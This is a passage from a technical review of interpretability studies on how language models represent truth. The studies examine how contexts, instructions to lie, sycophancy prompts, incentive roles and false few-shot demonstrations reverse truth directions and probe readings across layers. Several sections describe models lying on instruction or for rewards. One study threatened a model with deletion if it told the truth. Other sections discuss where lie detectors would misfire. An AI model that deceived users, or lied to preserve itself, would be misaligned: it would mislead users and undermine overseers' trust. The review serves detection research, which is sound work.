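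A more accurate probe doesn't necessarily use context more sensibly either. On the picture descriptions, the most accurate logistic regression probe trained without premises was at layer 13. It gave supported hypotheses an average score of 0.67 when the supporting description was labelled correct and 0.75 when it was labelled incorrect, though the first score should be higher. The layer 20 probe was less accurate (75% instead of 85%) but had the scores in the right order, at 0.65 and 0.57. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the layer 13 probe had partly learned patterns in how the hypotheses were worded.

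They also tested whether the truth direction helps carry information from one sentence to the next. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they moved the activations of an affirmed premise toward the false side. This lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise, by around ten percentage points at most, and raised the probability of hypotheses that the premise contradicted. As in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the difference-in-means direction. This is causal evidence that a prompt can change a statement's truth score by changing how the model represents earlier sentences.

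In Llama2-7b, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was better than chance and also ignored the premises. This weakens the hope of finding a belief that stays fixed whatever the prompt contains. Instruction tuning also seems to affect how much context matters. In its later layers, the tuned version of OLMo was much more sensitive than the base version to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. Tuning may have trained it to treat what the prompt says as true. Most experiments on lying use instruction-tuned models.

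### How far context turns the direction

*How Context Shapes Truth* measured the turn itself, in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, the researchers wrote one prompt that told the model to support it and one that told it to refute it, and ran both with and without a passage of context. They recorded the activations just before the first word of the response. For a true claim, the supporting response is the true one. For a false claim, the refuting response is. The "truth vector" for claim $k$ is the activation before the true response minus the activation before the false one. Writing $v_{k,c}$ for this vector with context and $v_{k,nc}$ for the vector without it, the two measures are

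$$\theta_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\|v_{k,c}\|\,\|v_{k,nc}\|}\right), \qquad m_k = \frac{\|v_{k,c}\|^2}{\|v_{k,nc}\|^2}.$$

The angle $\theta_k$ measures how far the context turns the vector, and the relative magnitude $m_k$ shows whether the context moves the two responses further apart. Because the lengths are squared, a relative magnitude of 1.34 means the vector is about 1.16 times as long.

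These vectors mix truth with the required answer. The subtraction removes anything the model represents about the claim alone, since that is the same in both prompts, and leaves the difference between preparing to support the claim and preparing to refute it. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a claim would reverse both $v_{k,c}$ and $v_{k,nc}$, leaving $\theta_k$ and $m_k$ unchanged. One of the two prompts also always calls for a false response. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about truth than its name for the vectors suggests, but it does show how much added text can change the geometry when the instructions stay the same.

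In all four models, the vectors with and without context were close to perpendicular in the early layers and then became more aligned. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle levelled off or rose, depending on the dataset, but never reached zero. The magnitude usually peaked in the middle layers. In the final layer of Llama, context lengthened the vector significantly on seven of the eight datasets, with relative magnitudes between 1.06 and 1.34, while the other models gave mixed results.

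The researchers then replaced the relevant passages with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, passages from Wikipedia, or passages belonging to other claims. On political fact-checks, relevant context turned Llama's final-layer vector 12 to 14 degrees further than random text did. The difference was 1 to 7 degrees on geographical fact-checks, and on one legal dataset random text turned the vector further than relevant context did. In the two smaller models, relevance mainly affected the vector's length. SmolLM's vector was significantly longer with relevant context in nearly every comparison, even where the angle was no larger.

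Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training consistently turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more. The angle for contradicting passages kept growing in the later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which might reflect a conflict between the passage and what the model had learned. But the analysis kept only claims where the model followed all four instructions, so these results describe a selected set of claims. With context added, Llama complied on 51% of the contradicting prompts and 41% of the agreeing ones.

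A passage that contradicts the model's memory can also make the angle grow in later layers, even when the instruction stays the same, so this growth isn't specific to lying.

### What a study of lying has to subtract

Researchers should compare the lying direction with an honest direction from a prompt of the same form, because comparing it with the direction from bare statements can mislead. For example, if the bare direction is $(1, 0)$, the honest-question direction is $(0, 1)$ and the lying direction is $(0, -1)$, both prompts turn the bare direction by 90 degrees. They therefore look equally disruptive, even though the honest and lying directions are opposites. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing honest and lying prompts directly.

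Comparing two honest prompts with different wording can then show how much of the remaining angle is ordinary variation. If their directions have a cosine of 0.6, a cosine of 0.5 between an honest and a lying prompt is weak evidence that lying changed the direction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) has a suitable design, with a neutral prompt alongside the truthful and deceptive ones. All three ask for "True" or "False", and the neutral and truthful prompts call for the same answer. Another honest prompt, padded with irrelevant text to the length of the lying one, would control for the effect that Schouten and colleagues found.

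Scores also need a baseline, so *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) subtracts each probe's median score on Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests and responses. This removes a constant offset but can't correct for a direction that has turned. In the same paper, the choice of system prompt used to build a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the training data. The paper attributes this to the different kinds of deceptive intent in the prompts. Wording could also explain some of it, and writing several prompts for each kind of intent could test this.

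A full inversion is harder to explain by ordinary wording than a loss of accuracy, but it isn't unique to lying. Negated statements can invert a probe in early layers, and asking whether a statement is *incorrect* reverses the required answer while the model stays honest. An experiment that attributes an inversion to deception also needs to test such honest prompts.

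## Instructions to lie: the fact is retrieved, then reversed across layers

A lie instruction reverses the required answer without changing the statement. Researchers can therefore run a model on the same statement with an honest system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and with one that tells it to lie, then look for the layer where the two runs diverge. When a model follows both prompts, a probe trained only on honest runs tends to work on the lying run in early layers and give inverted readings in later ones. The usual interpretation is that the model retrieves the fact and then reverses it. Several experiments document the reversal, but the evidence for a separate retrieval stage before it is weaker.

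### Instructed lying in LLaMA-2-70B

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran an early version of this comparison on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. They used only those of Azaria and Mitchell's statements that a much smaller version of the model classified correctly with a probability above 0.85, so a wrong answer from the large model was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

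When told to answer "in a lying manner", the model seemed biased towards the word "False", because it tended to put filler such as "That's simple!" before "True". Campbell and colleagues therefore wrote the start of the reply themselves ("Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely"), so that the next word had to be the verdict. Accuracy was then above 95% with the best honest prompts and often below 5% with the best lying ones.

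One prompt in the experiment told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones as part of an evaluation, without mentioning lies. The model mostly did not follow this instruction, and its accuracy on science facts stayed between 81% and 91%. The experiment therefore can't compare lying with reversing answers when the prompt doesn't mention lies.

Campbell and colleagues trained a separate truth probe on each attention head's output at the last token. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, with accuracies reaching 90%. In later layers, many were only around 10% accurate on lying runs, so they usually labelled true statements false and false statements true. Across the layers, the weights of probes trained on honest runs and those trained on lying runs also went from closely aligned to nearly opposite.

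They then used activation patching to find the components responsible. Copying head outputs from the honest run into the lying run at layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To narrow this down, they left out one head at a time on 50 statements. Accuracy dropped for only 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total. Patching those 46 alone raised accuracy to 83%, more than patching every head in the five layers, perhaps because some of the other heads counteract the change.

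Copying the same heads' outputs from a lying run into an honest one also made the model lie, cutting its accuracy on science facts from 96% to 20%. But the result depended on the wording of the lie instruction. For a prompt asking for answers "in a deceptive manner", patching honest outputs into the lying run raised accuracy from 8% to 89%, while patching lying outputs into the honest run lowered accuracy only to 71%. For a prompt asking for "inaccurate" answers, patching the lying run raised accuracy to only 44% with the same opening words for the reply, and to 74% with different ones.

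These patches covered the last 25 token positions. When Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads at the last token alone, accuracy rose from 4% to 9%. Patching the last five positions raised it to 35%, and patching the last fifteen raised it to 70%. So although the probes detect the reversal at the last token, much of the computation behind it takes place at earlier ones.

It is unclear what information the 46 heads carry. Their outputs in an honest run could contain the instruction to be honest, the truth of the statement or the honest answer, and copying any of these could correct the reply. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal they found might be in a truth signal, an intent signal or something more general, such as the answer tokens.

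One of their measurements counts against the simplest version of the answer-token account. They calculated how much each layer's attention output directly favoured "True" over "False" as the next word. Layers before 40 contributed little or nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of the effect, yet the probes' readings had already reversed by about layer 23. The signal that reverses there does not yet directly favour a particular word, but it could still be a planned answer that later layers turn into a word.

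### Uneven obedience and probes trained separately for each prompt

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, by Long, Fu and colleagues, makes a similar comparison in newer models. The deceptive prompt calls the model a dishonest assistant and tells it to assess the statement "incorrectly". The truthful prompt calls it an honest assistant and asks for a correct assessment, and the neutral prompt just asks for an assessment. The models varied widely in how consistently they followed the instructions.

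| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, deceptive prompt | Accuracy, deceptive prompt, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 49% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% | 69% |

The first two columns of figures are for affirmative statements. A model that always followed the deceptive prompt would score 0%. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B came close, and both followed it much less often on negated statements. Mistral-7B still mostly answered truthfully. Gemma-2-2B scored about 50% on nearly every dataset, as it would if it gave the same answer to everything. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the larger Llama lied less than the smaller one. Averaging all of a model's runs under a lie instruction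 may therefore mix lies with honest answers.

Long and colleagues trained probes on the two most obedient models and found that accuracy peaked near layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B under all three prompts. They argue that "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" predicts the answer under each prompt, and infer that the model preserves the fact while later layers change only which word it selects.

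The inference doesn't follow, because each prompt and layer had its own probe, so there was no single hyperplane. The label was also the answer the prompt required, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) confirms when describing the same setup. Under the deceptive prompt, the true statement "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is labelled "False". Reversing the sign of a probe that predicts this label gives one that predicts the truth equally well, so the original probe's accuracy can't show whether the activations contain the truth, its opposite or both.

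Training the probe on truthful prompts and then applying it unchanged to deceptive ones would have been more informative. Campbell and colleagues did this in LLaMA-2-70B, and many of their probes inverted well before the layers that select the word. That is hard to reconcile with a change confined to late word selection, at least in that model. Splitting the deceptive runs by whether the model obeyed would also have helped, because Llama-3.1-8B disobeyed on about a third of the negated statements, where the required answer differs from the one it gave.

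Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation with a few active features from a large set (16,384 per layer for Gemma-2-9B). They averaged the features over all statements for each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truthful and neutral averages stayed close in every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between about layers 10 and 16.

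They take this as evidence that the instruction changes the truth direction. However, each average covers true and false statements together, so most of the difference between the two groups cancels out. If the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" shifted every activation by the same amount, the averages would move apart in the same way even if the truth direction stayed fixed. The individual features that were active under one prompt and nearly inactive under the other could also be tracking only the instruction. These results help locate where the instruction takes effect, but they provide little evidence about what happens to the truth signal.

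### How the truth direction turns

Isolating the truth signal requires comparing true and false statements separately under each prompt. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, an earlier blog post by a co-author of *Representations in Motion*, does this for 15 models and describes three stages. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the honest and lying prompts form separate clusters around layers 8 to 9, and true and false statements separate around layers 13 to 14. The truth directions under the two prompts then go from parallel to perpendicular, and are opposite by about layer 19. The post calls this "rotation" but questions whether the word is accurate, and suggests that the model may instead project the lying activations into a different subspace.

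The reversal also seems to depend on whether the model obeys the instruction to lie. Qwen-1.8B-chat never lied when told to, and its two truth directions stayed almost parallel through the last layer. Qwen-14B-chat lied most of the time, and its directions turned only part of the way toward opposite. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* extends the analysis to 20 models and likewise finds that progress through the third stage predicts whether a model can lie. We would expect this if the later truth directions depend on the answer the model is about to give.

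Yang and colleagues put numbers on the turn, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 156 system prompts that ask for false answers in different ways, from "Lie on the following question" to "Give answers that oppose what is true." They compared each with one fixed honest prompt, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements and trivia questions. At every layer, they calculated the cosine $c$ between the two difference-in-means truth directions. The rotation score $r$ is the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

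$$r = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{early},\ j\,\in\,\text{late}} (c_i - c_j).$$

If the cosine falls from 0.9 at layer 6 to $-0.6$ at layer 28, and no other pair of layers has a larger drop, $r$ is 1.5. An $r$ of 0 means no rotation, and 2 means a turn from parallel to opposite.

The directions started out nearly parallel, began to diverge at around layer 9, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. The average score over the lying prompts was 1.447. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the late cosine must have averaged about $-0.45$ or lower, though not much lower if the early directions were close to parallel. So "nearly opposite" describes the strongest prompts better than the typical one. In the two-component model, a cosine of $-0.45$ would mean that the answer signal was about 1.6 times as strong as the truth signal, so the two directions would still share a sizeable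 part. But sampling noise pulls measured cosines toward 0, so the directions may have turned further than measured.

The pattern also appeared in two other models. It was weaker and noisier in OLMo-3-7B, which followed the lie instructions less reliably.

### One statement through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is the false statement "Antananarivo is a name of a country." Llama-3.1-8B answers "False" when given the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and "True" when told to lie. Several experiments on this model show roughly what happens between the prompt and the answer.

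In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through a chat model when it lies in answer to questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" A chat model's input contains a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. The researchers blocked particular connections to these tokens and measured how much worse the model became at lying. They found that the formatting tokens take in information from the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10, and from the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 to 12. The last token then collects the result at around layer 13. When the researchers decoded the vectors at the formatting tokens into words, they found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the reply had begun. They did not find the same use of these tokens when the model told the truth.

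| Layers (of 32) | What happens in Llama-3.1-8B | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Honest and lying truth directions begin to part | Yang and colleagues |
| About 10 | Formatting tokens draw on the subject of the question | Huan and colleagues |
| 10–16 | Average features under truthful and deceptive prompts move apart | Long and colleagues |
| 11–12 | Formatting tokens draw on the words that ask for a lie | Huan and colleagues |
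| 13 | The last token collects information from the formatting tokens | Huan and colleagues |
| 13–15 | Location of the heads with the largest effect on the answer | Yang and colleagues |
| 15–17 | Probes along the general truth direction are most accurate | Long and colleagues |

Most of this happens between a quarter and a half of the way through the model, which is too early to be only a change in the final choice of word. The table also casts doubt on the claim that the model retrieves the fact and then reverses it. In Long and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, a probe along the general truth direction was only 59% accurate at layer 9 under the truthful prompt and 58% under the deceptive one, rising to 77% and 73% at layer 13. The truth signal was thus still forming when the two directions began to diverge. Long and colleagues' test statements were probably harder than Yang and colleagues',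 so the layers may not match exactly. But in the Llama-2-7b results, too, the turn begins at about the layer where true and false statements first separate.

Parallel directions in the early layers are weak evidence of retrieval, because the honest and lying runs use the same statements. If the false statements happen to contain longer words, for example, the difference between the true and false averages will reflect word length under both prompts, and the two directions will be parallel even if the model hasn't retrieved the facts. Campbell and colleagues' transfer test is better evidence, because probes trained only on the honest run had to classify statements correctly in the lying run. It supports an early truth signal that both prompts share, at least in a 70-billion-parameter model.

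Opposite truth directions in the last layers are also not very surprising, because the activations just before the reply have to lead to either "True" or "False". If the model obeys a lie instruction, true statements lead to "False", so the late truth directions for honest and lying replies have to differ in whatever part of the activation determines the word. It is more informative to ask how early the reversal begins and how much of what the two directions share remains after it.

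### The same turn without a lie

If the turn comes from reversing an answer, it should also occur when the reversed answer is true. Yang and colleagues tested this with a question about left and right. Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and a plant stands on Alice's left. The model has to say where the plant is from Alice's point of view in the control condition and from Bob's in the other, which changes the correct answer from "left" to "right". The direction between "left" and "right", always defined from Alice's side, turned almost as far as the truth direction did under lying.

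| Task | Number of prompts | Average $r$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The p-values come from shuffling the labels (true and false, or left and right) 10,000 times and recalculating $r$ each time. A low p-value means that shuffled labels rarely gave such a high $r$.

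The spatial result shows that rotation also occurs without deception, so a monitor that treated rotation as a sign of deception would raise a false alarm whenever a model took someone else's point of view. The result also makes it less plausible that rotation under lying reflects a changed belief. The prompt places the plant on Alice's left, and answering correctly for Bob doesn't require the model to stop representing that. Similar geometry doesn't prove that the two tasks share a mechanism, but an answer variable would explain both.

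The result is less clear for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user regardless of the facts. The system prompt told the model to agree with the user, and the user stated a wrong opinion ("I think this is True"). Yang and colleagues describe the same two-stage pattern as in lying, but the score was no higher than the typical score with shuffled labels. This test may be too strict, because a random split of the statements will usually put a few more true ones on one side. The shuffled directions can then point partly along the truth direction and turn with it.

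Another problem with the design is that the user's opinion was always wrong, so the word "True" appeared after every false statement and "False" after every true one. In Yang and colleagues' example, the control prompt contained no opinion. Some of the measured reversal could therefore come from the user's words rather than from how the model processed the fact. Mixing right and wrong opinions would separate the two effects.

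Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between conditions in each task. The rankings for instructed lying and sycophancy correlated at 0.73 to 0.93 in seven models, which suggests that the two share components. Some of this overlap is probably generic, because even unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, shared 4 to 7 times as many top heads as chance would predict. For lying and sycophancy, the figure was about 25 times in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, but only 5.5 times in Gemma-2-2B and 7 times in Gemma-2-9B.

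Yang and colleagues included hallucination as a negative control. They sampled ten responses to each question and compared questions the model got right at least eight times with ones it got wrong at least eight times. When the model didn't know the answer, true and false statements separated less cleanly, and the activations formed curves instead of two clusters along a line. They conclude that there was no stable fact to transform. The control is imperfect because a model that is reliably wrong also says "True" to false statements. An answer signal should therefore reverse here as well, and the score of 0.881 was higher than shuffled labels would explain. The known and unknown sets also contain different questions, so there was less reason to expect the early directions to be parallel.

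### What the patched heads carry

To look for causes, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs in lying runs, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Most heads had little effect on their own. They then ranked the heads by effect and replaced the outputs of up to 30 top-ranked heads together. A handful were enough to produce most of the change in the answer, and the truth direction turned further as the answer changed. Replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the direction.

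Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this points to a common cause and doesn't show that the turn in the truth direction produces the lie. Testing that would require turning the direction while leaving everything else in the run unchanged, then checking whether the answer changes.

Patching with averages provides evidence that Campbell and colleagues' patches could not. If an average covers equal numbers of true and false statements, it contains almost no information about whether the current statement is true. The patched heads could then pass on little more than the fact that the prompt asks for a lie, and later layers would have to combine this with the truth signal already present in the honest run to produce the wrong answer. On this reading, the heads in layers 13 to 15 carry the instruction, and the reversal happens after them. This remains a conjecture because Yang and colleagues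 don't specify which statements went into each average.

Huan and colleagues' work also suggests that lying depends on a small set of components. They searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying the most, and found that setting 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes. Removing such heads also made longer replies more truthful. When asked to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the unaltered model described a cook from New Orleans, while a version with 20 heads removed described the founder of Amazon. The model could evidently still retrieve the fact under a lie instruction, so the instruction is unlikely to have erased the model's belief.

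### When the model fails to lie

When a model told to lie tells the truth instead, the failed lie can show whether the truth direction follows the instruction or the answer the model gives. If it follows only the instruction, it should turn as far in failed lies as in successful ones. If it follows only the answer, it should hardly turn in failed lies.

The result lies between the two. Yang and colleagues report an average rotation score of 1.030 for failed lies and 1.448 for successful ones. However, the failures come from only six prompts, and because $r$ is based on the largest drop, noise in a small sample makes it too high. The numbers are compatible with a direction that mostly follows the model's answer or one that follows a mixture of both.

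Yang and colleagues traced each run's path through the layers by projecting it at every layer onto three directions: one from false to true statements, one between honest and lying runs in which the model followed its instructions, and one between successful and failed lies. The paths started close together and separated at around layer 9, about where the truth directions begin to diverge.

Failed lies followed the same path as successful ones along the direction between honest and lying runs, even though failed lies weren't used to define that direction. The model's activations therefore reflected the instruction to lie even when it went on to tell the truth. Honest runs followed the failed lies along the direction between successful and failed lies. Successful and failed lies differ there by definition, but the definition doesn't determine where honest runs fall. Failed lies matched neither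 honest runs nor successful lies along the truth direction.

The activations therefore seem to encode whether the model was told to lie separately from whether it does lie. A lie detector that reads the first signal would flag a model that was told to lie but refused, while one that reads the second would miss that the model was under pressure to lie. Models may also fail to lie mainly when the prompt is weakly worded, in which case the second signal would partly reflect the strength of the instruction.

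Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to test how well the paths distinguish honest runs, successful lies and failed lies. It was 90% accurate on new statements and 77% accurate on new system prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. Honest runs are easy to tell from lying ones because their prompts differ. With three equally common classes, a classifier that identified every honest run and chose at random between the two kinds of lie would score 67%. The 77% on new prompts therefore shows only a modest ability to predict whether a lie will succeed.

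### Lies that the prompt only rewards

In real use, people seldom ask a model outright to lie, so Yang and colleagues also gave the model roles that reward lying. In one example, the model is a Volkswagen salesman who has to make the sale, and a customer asks whether the rigged emissions test was an accident. In another, it is a legal assistant that earns a high reward if the client picks an expensive service they don't need. Neither prompt includes an instruction to deceive, and the model sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. The truth direction also turned across the layers in these settings.

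The path classifier transferred only partly between explicit lie instructions and assigned roles. When trained on explicit instructions, it was 68% accurate on the roles. When trained on the roles, it was 82% accurate on other role prompts and 76% accurate on explicit instructions. If the three classes were again equally common, a classifier could score about 68% by recognising the honest control prompts and guessing between the other two classes, so that result is weak evidence that an explicit lie and a salesman's lie look alike inside the model. The 76% accuracy in the other direction is somewhat stronger evidence.

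Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a similar imbalance in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with probes that distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. Probes trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 when computed from the response, but close to 0 at the last token of the prompt. At that token, even a probe trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 on other examples of uninstructed deception.

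Whether a model will lie seems to be determined before its reply begins if it is explicitly told to lie, but may be determined during the reply if it has only an incentive. Yang and colleagues' role prompts required an immediate yes or no, which could explain why the reversal was already visible in their data.

The incentive can also be a threat. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) told a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. They identified deception with 89% accuracy using a direction in the model's activations. But they obtained that direction by comparing the same statements under different prompts, so it may partly track the threat. It also doesn't show whether the truth direction reversed.

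## Wrong examples and wrong user opinions: the layer where the right answer is overridden

A model can give false answers without being told to lie, such as when the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers or the user states a wrong opinion before asking a question. When researchers decoded the middle layers of models given wrong examples, they often found the right answer and concluded that later layers override it. The evidence for overriding is weaker with wrong opinions, because the right answer may never form at the position where researchers look for it.

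A few-shot prompt shows a model several worked examples, called demonstrations, and then a new case to complete. Learning the task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. The made-up prompt below asks for the sentiment of film reviews, and the two right-hand columns show correct and flipped versions of the examples.

| Review | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| "A joyless mess." | negative | positive |
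| "Funny from start to finish." | positive | negative |
| "I want those two hours back." | negative | positive |
| "The best film of the year." | (model answers) | (model answers) |

After the flipped examples, a model that follows the pattern answers "negative". The examples may have deceived it and changed its belief about the last review, so that it now represents the review as unfavourable. If its belief hasn't changed, it may be copying the label that followed similar reviews. It may also have inferred a new task in which "negative" is the word for a favourable review, in which case its answer isn't really false.

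### The logit lens

Most of the evidence comes from a method called the logit lens, which an author writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To predict the next word, a model takes the last token's vector after the final layer, rescales it (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to the vector from an earlier layer $\ell$:

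$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after $\ell$ did nothing.

Suppose that vectors have two numbers, that the row for "positive" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "negative" is $(0, 1)$, and that we can ignore the rescaling. If the vector at a middle layer is $(2, 1)$, the scores are 2 and 1, and "positive" gets 73% of the probability shared between the two words. If later layers add $(0, 3)$, the vector becomes $(2, 4)$ and "positive" drops to 12%. The decoded answer has reversed, even though the score for "positive" is still 2. A reversal under the logit lens therefore doesn't show that the model lost the earlier signal.

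### The critical layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used this method to study false demonstrations in 11 models. Eight were base models, trained only to predict text, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. They included GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic and whether one sentence follows from another.

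Prompts contained up to 40 demonstrations. In the main condition, the labels were permuted, so each class consistently received another class's label. In a second condition the labels were random, and in a third half were correct and half permuted. Because models often favour one label whatever the input, Halawi and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy. With two labels, the model counts as correct if it gives the right label a higher probability than that label's median across the dataset.

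With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after permuted labels than after correct ones. The gap was 15 points for random labels and 12 for half-correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's tendency to choose the particular wrong label that the permuted examples called for doubled over the 40 demonstrations, so confusion alone doesn't explain its errors.

In the early layers, decoded accuracy was similar for correct and permuted labels. The two then diverged sharply, as accuracy kept rising after correct labels and fell after permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues call the point of divergence the critical layer and place it where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. It was at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

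If later layers override the right answer, removing them should raise accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy across the 14 datasets for three models, with and without the layers after a chosen point (layer 30 in GPT-2-XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX).

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
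|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear gain on average. The gains in GPT-NeoX were small but fairly consistent, since stopping after layer 27 beat running the full model on 14 of 16 datasets (two of them toy tasks). Even in GPT-J, much of the accuracy loss from permuted labels had already occurred by layer 16, where accuracy was 16 points lower than with correct labels.

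The pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for one set of film reviews, and accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when all the demonstrations were correct, so some of the gain may be unrelated to false labels.

Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is a more demanding test than a probe, because it reads only the directions that the model uses to produce its output, while a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. That is a good argument that the model's middle layers lean toward the right answer in a usable form. But a decoded answer is weaker evidence about belief than a frozen truth probe that still works. The logit lens reads a preference for a word such as "positive", which may just be an early draft of the answer. It doesn't show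 whether the model also represents the review as favourable, separately from what it is going to output.

Calibration adds to the difficulty, because without it, accuracy in the early layers fell to the baseline on some datasets. In those cases, the early layers gave the right label more probability than they usually gave that label, but didn't make it the most likely one. The experiment by Burns and colleagues is still the closest thing to a probe test with false demonstrations, but its scoring couldn't have detected a complete swap of true and false.

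### Heads that copy false labels

In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on permuted labels to 47.6%, almost the same accuracy as when those layers were removed completely. Removing only the feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for particular heads that bring in the false labels.

The idea of a false induction head builds on the induction head, a known kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the current token is "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. A false induction head would similarly attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the current input, and make those labels more likely even when they are wrong.

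To find such heads, Halawi and colleagues calculated a prefix-matching score for each head $h$:

$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i),$$

where $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is how much attention the head pays to the label of example $i$ when the input is $x$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. They used a toy task that sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the input is "beet". A head with 60% of its attention on the labels of earlier plants and 20% on the labels of sports and animals scores $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. In the three models they show, these scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

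They then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this reduced the gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had selected the five heads using only the toy task, so the heads' role isn't specific to one dataset. These heads also directly raised the logit of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, while the difference for random heads averaged about zero.

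But these heads leave about 60% of the gap unexplained. Removing them also helped less with other kinds of false demonstration, reducing the gap by 31% for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones. Some of the remaining gap could come from heads that the search missed, and on the toy task, removing more of the high-scoring heads helped more. The method may also understate what the five heads do. If a head's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which can lower accuracy for unrelated reasons. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing each output with its average instead.

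*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where the examples show sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. It warns against removing false induction heads to make a model more truthful, because similar heads help models learn useful tasks, such as a cipher or base-8 addition, from examples.

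### Deceived, copying or doing a new task

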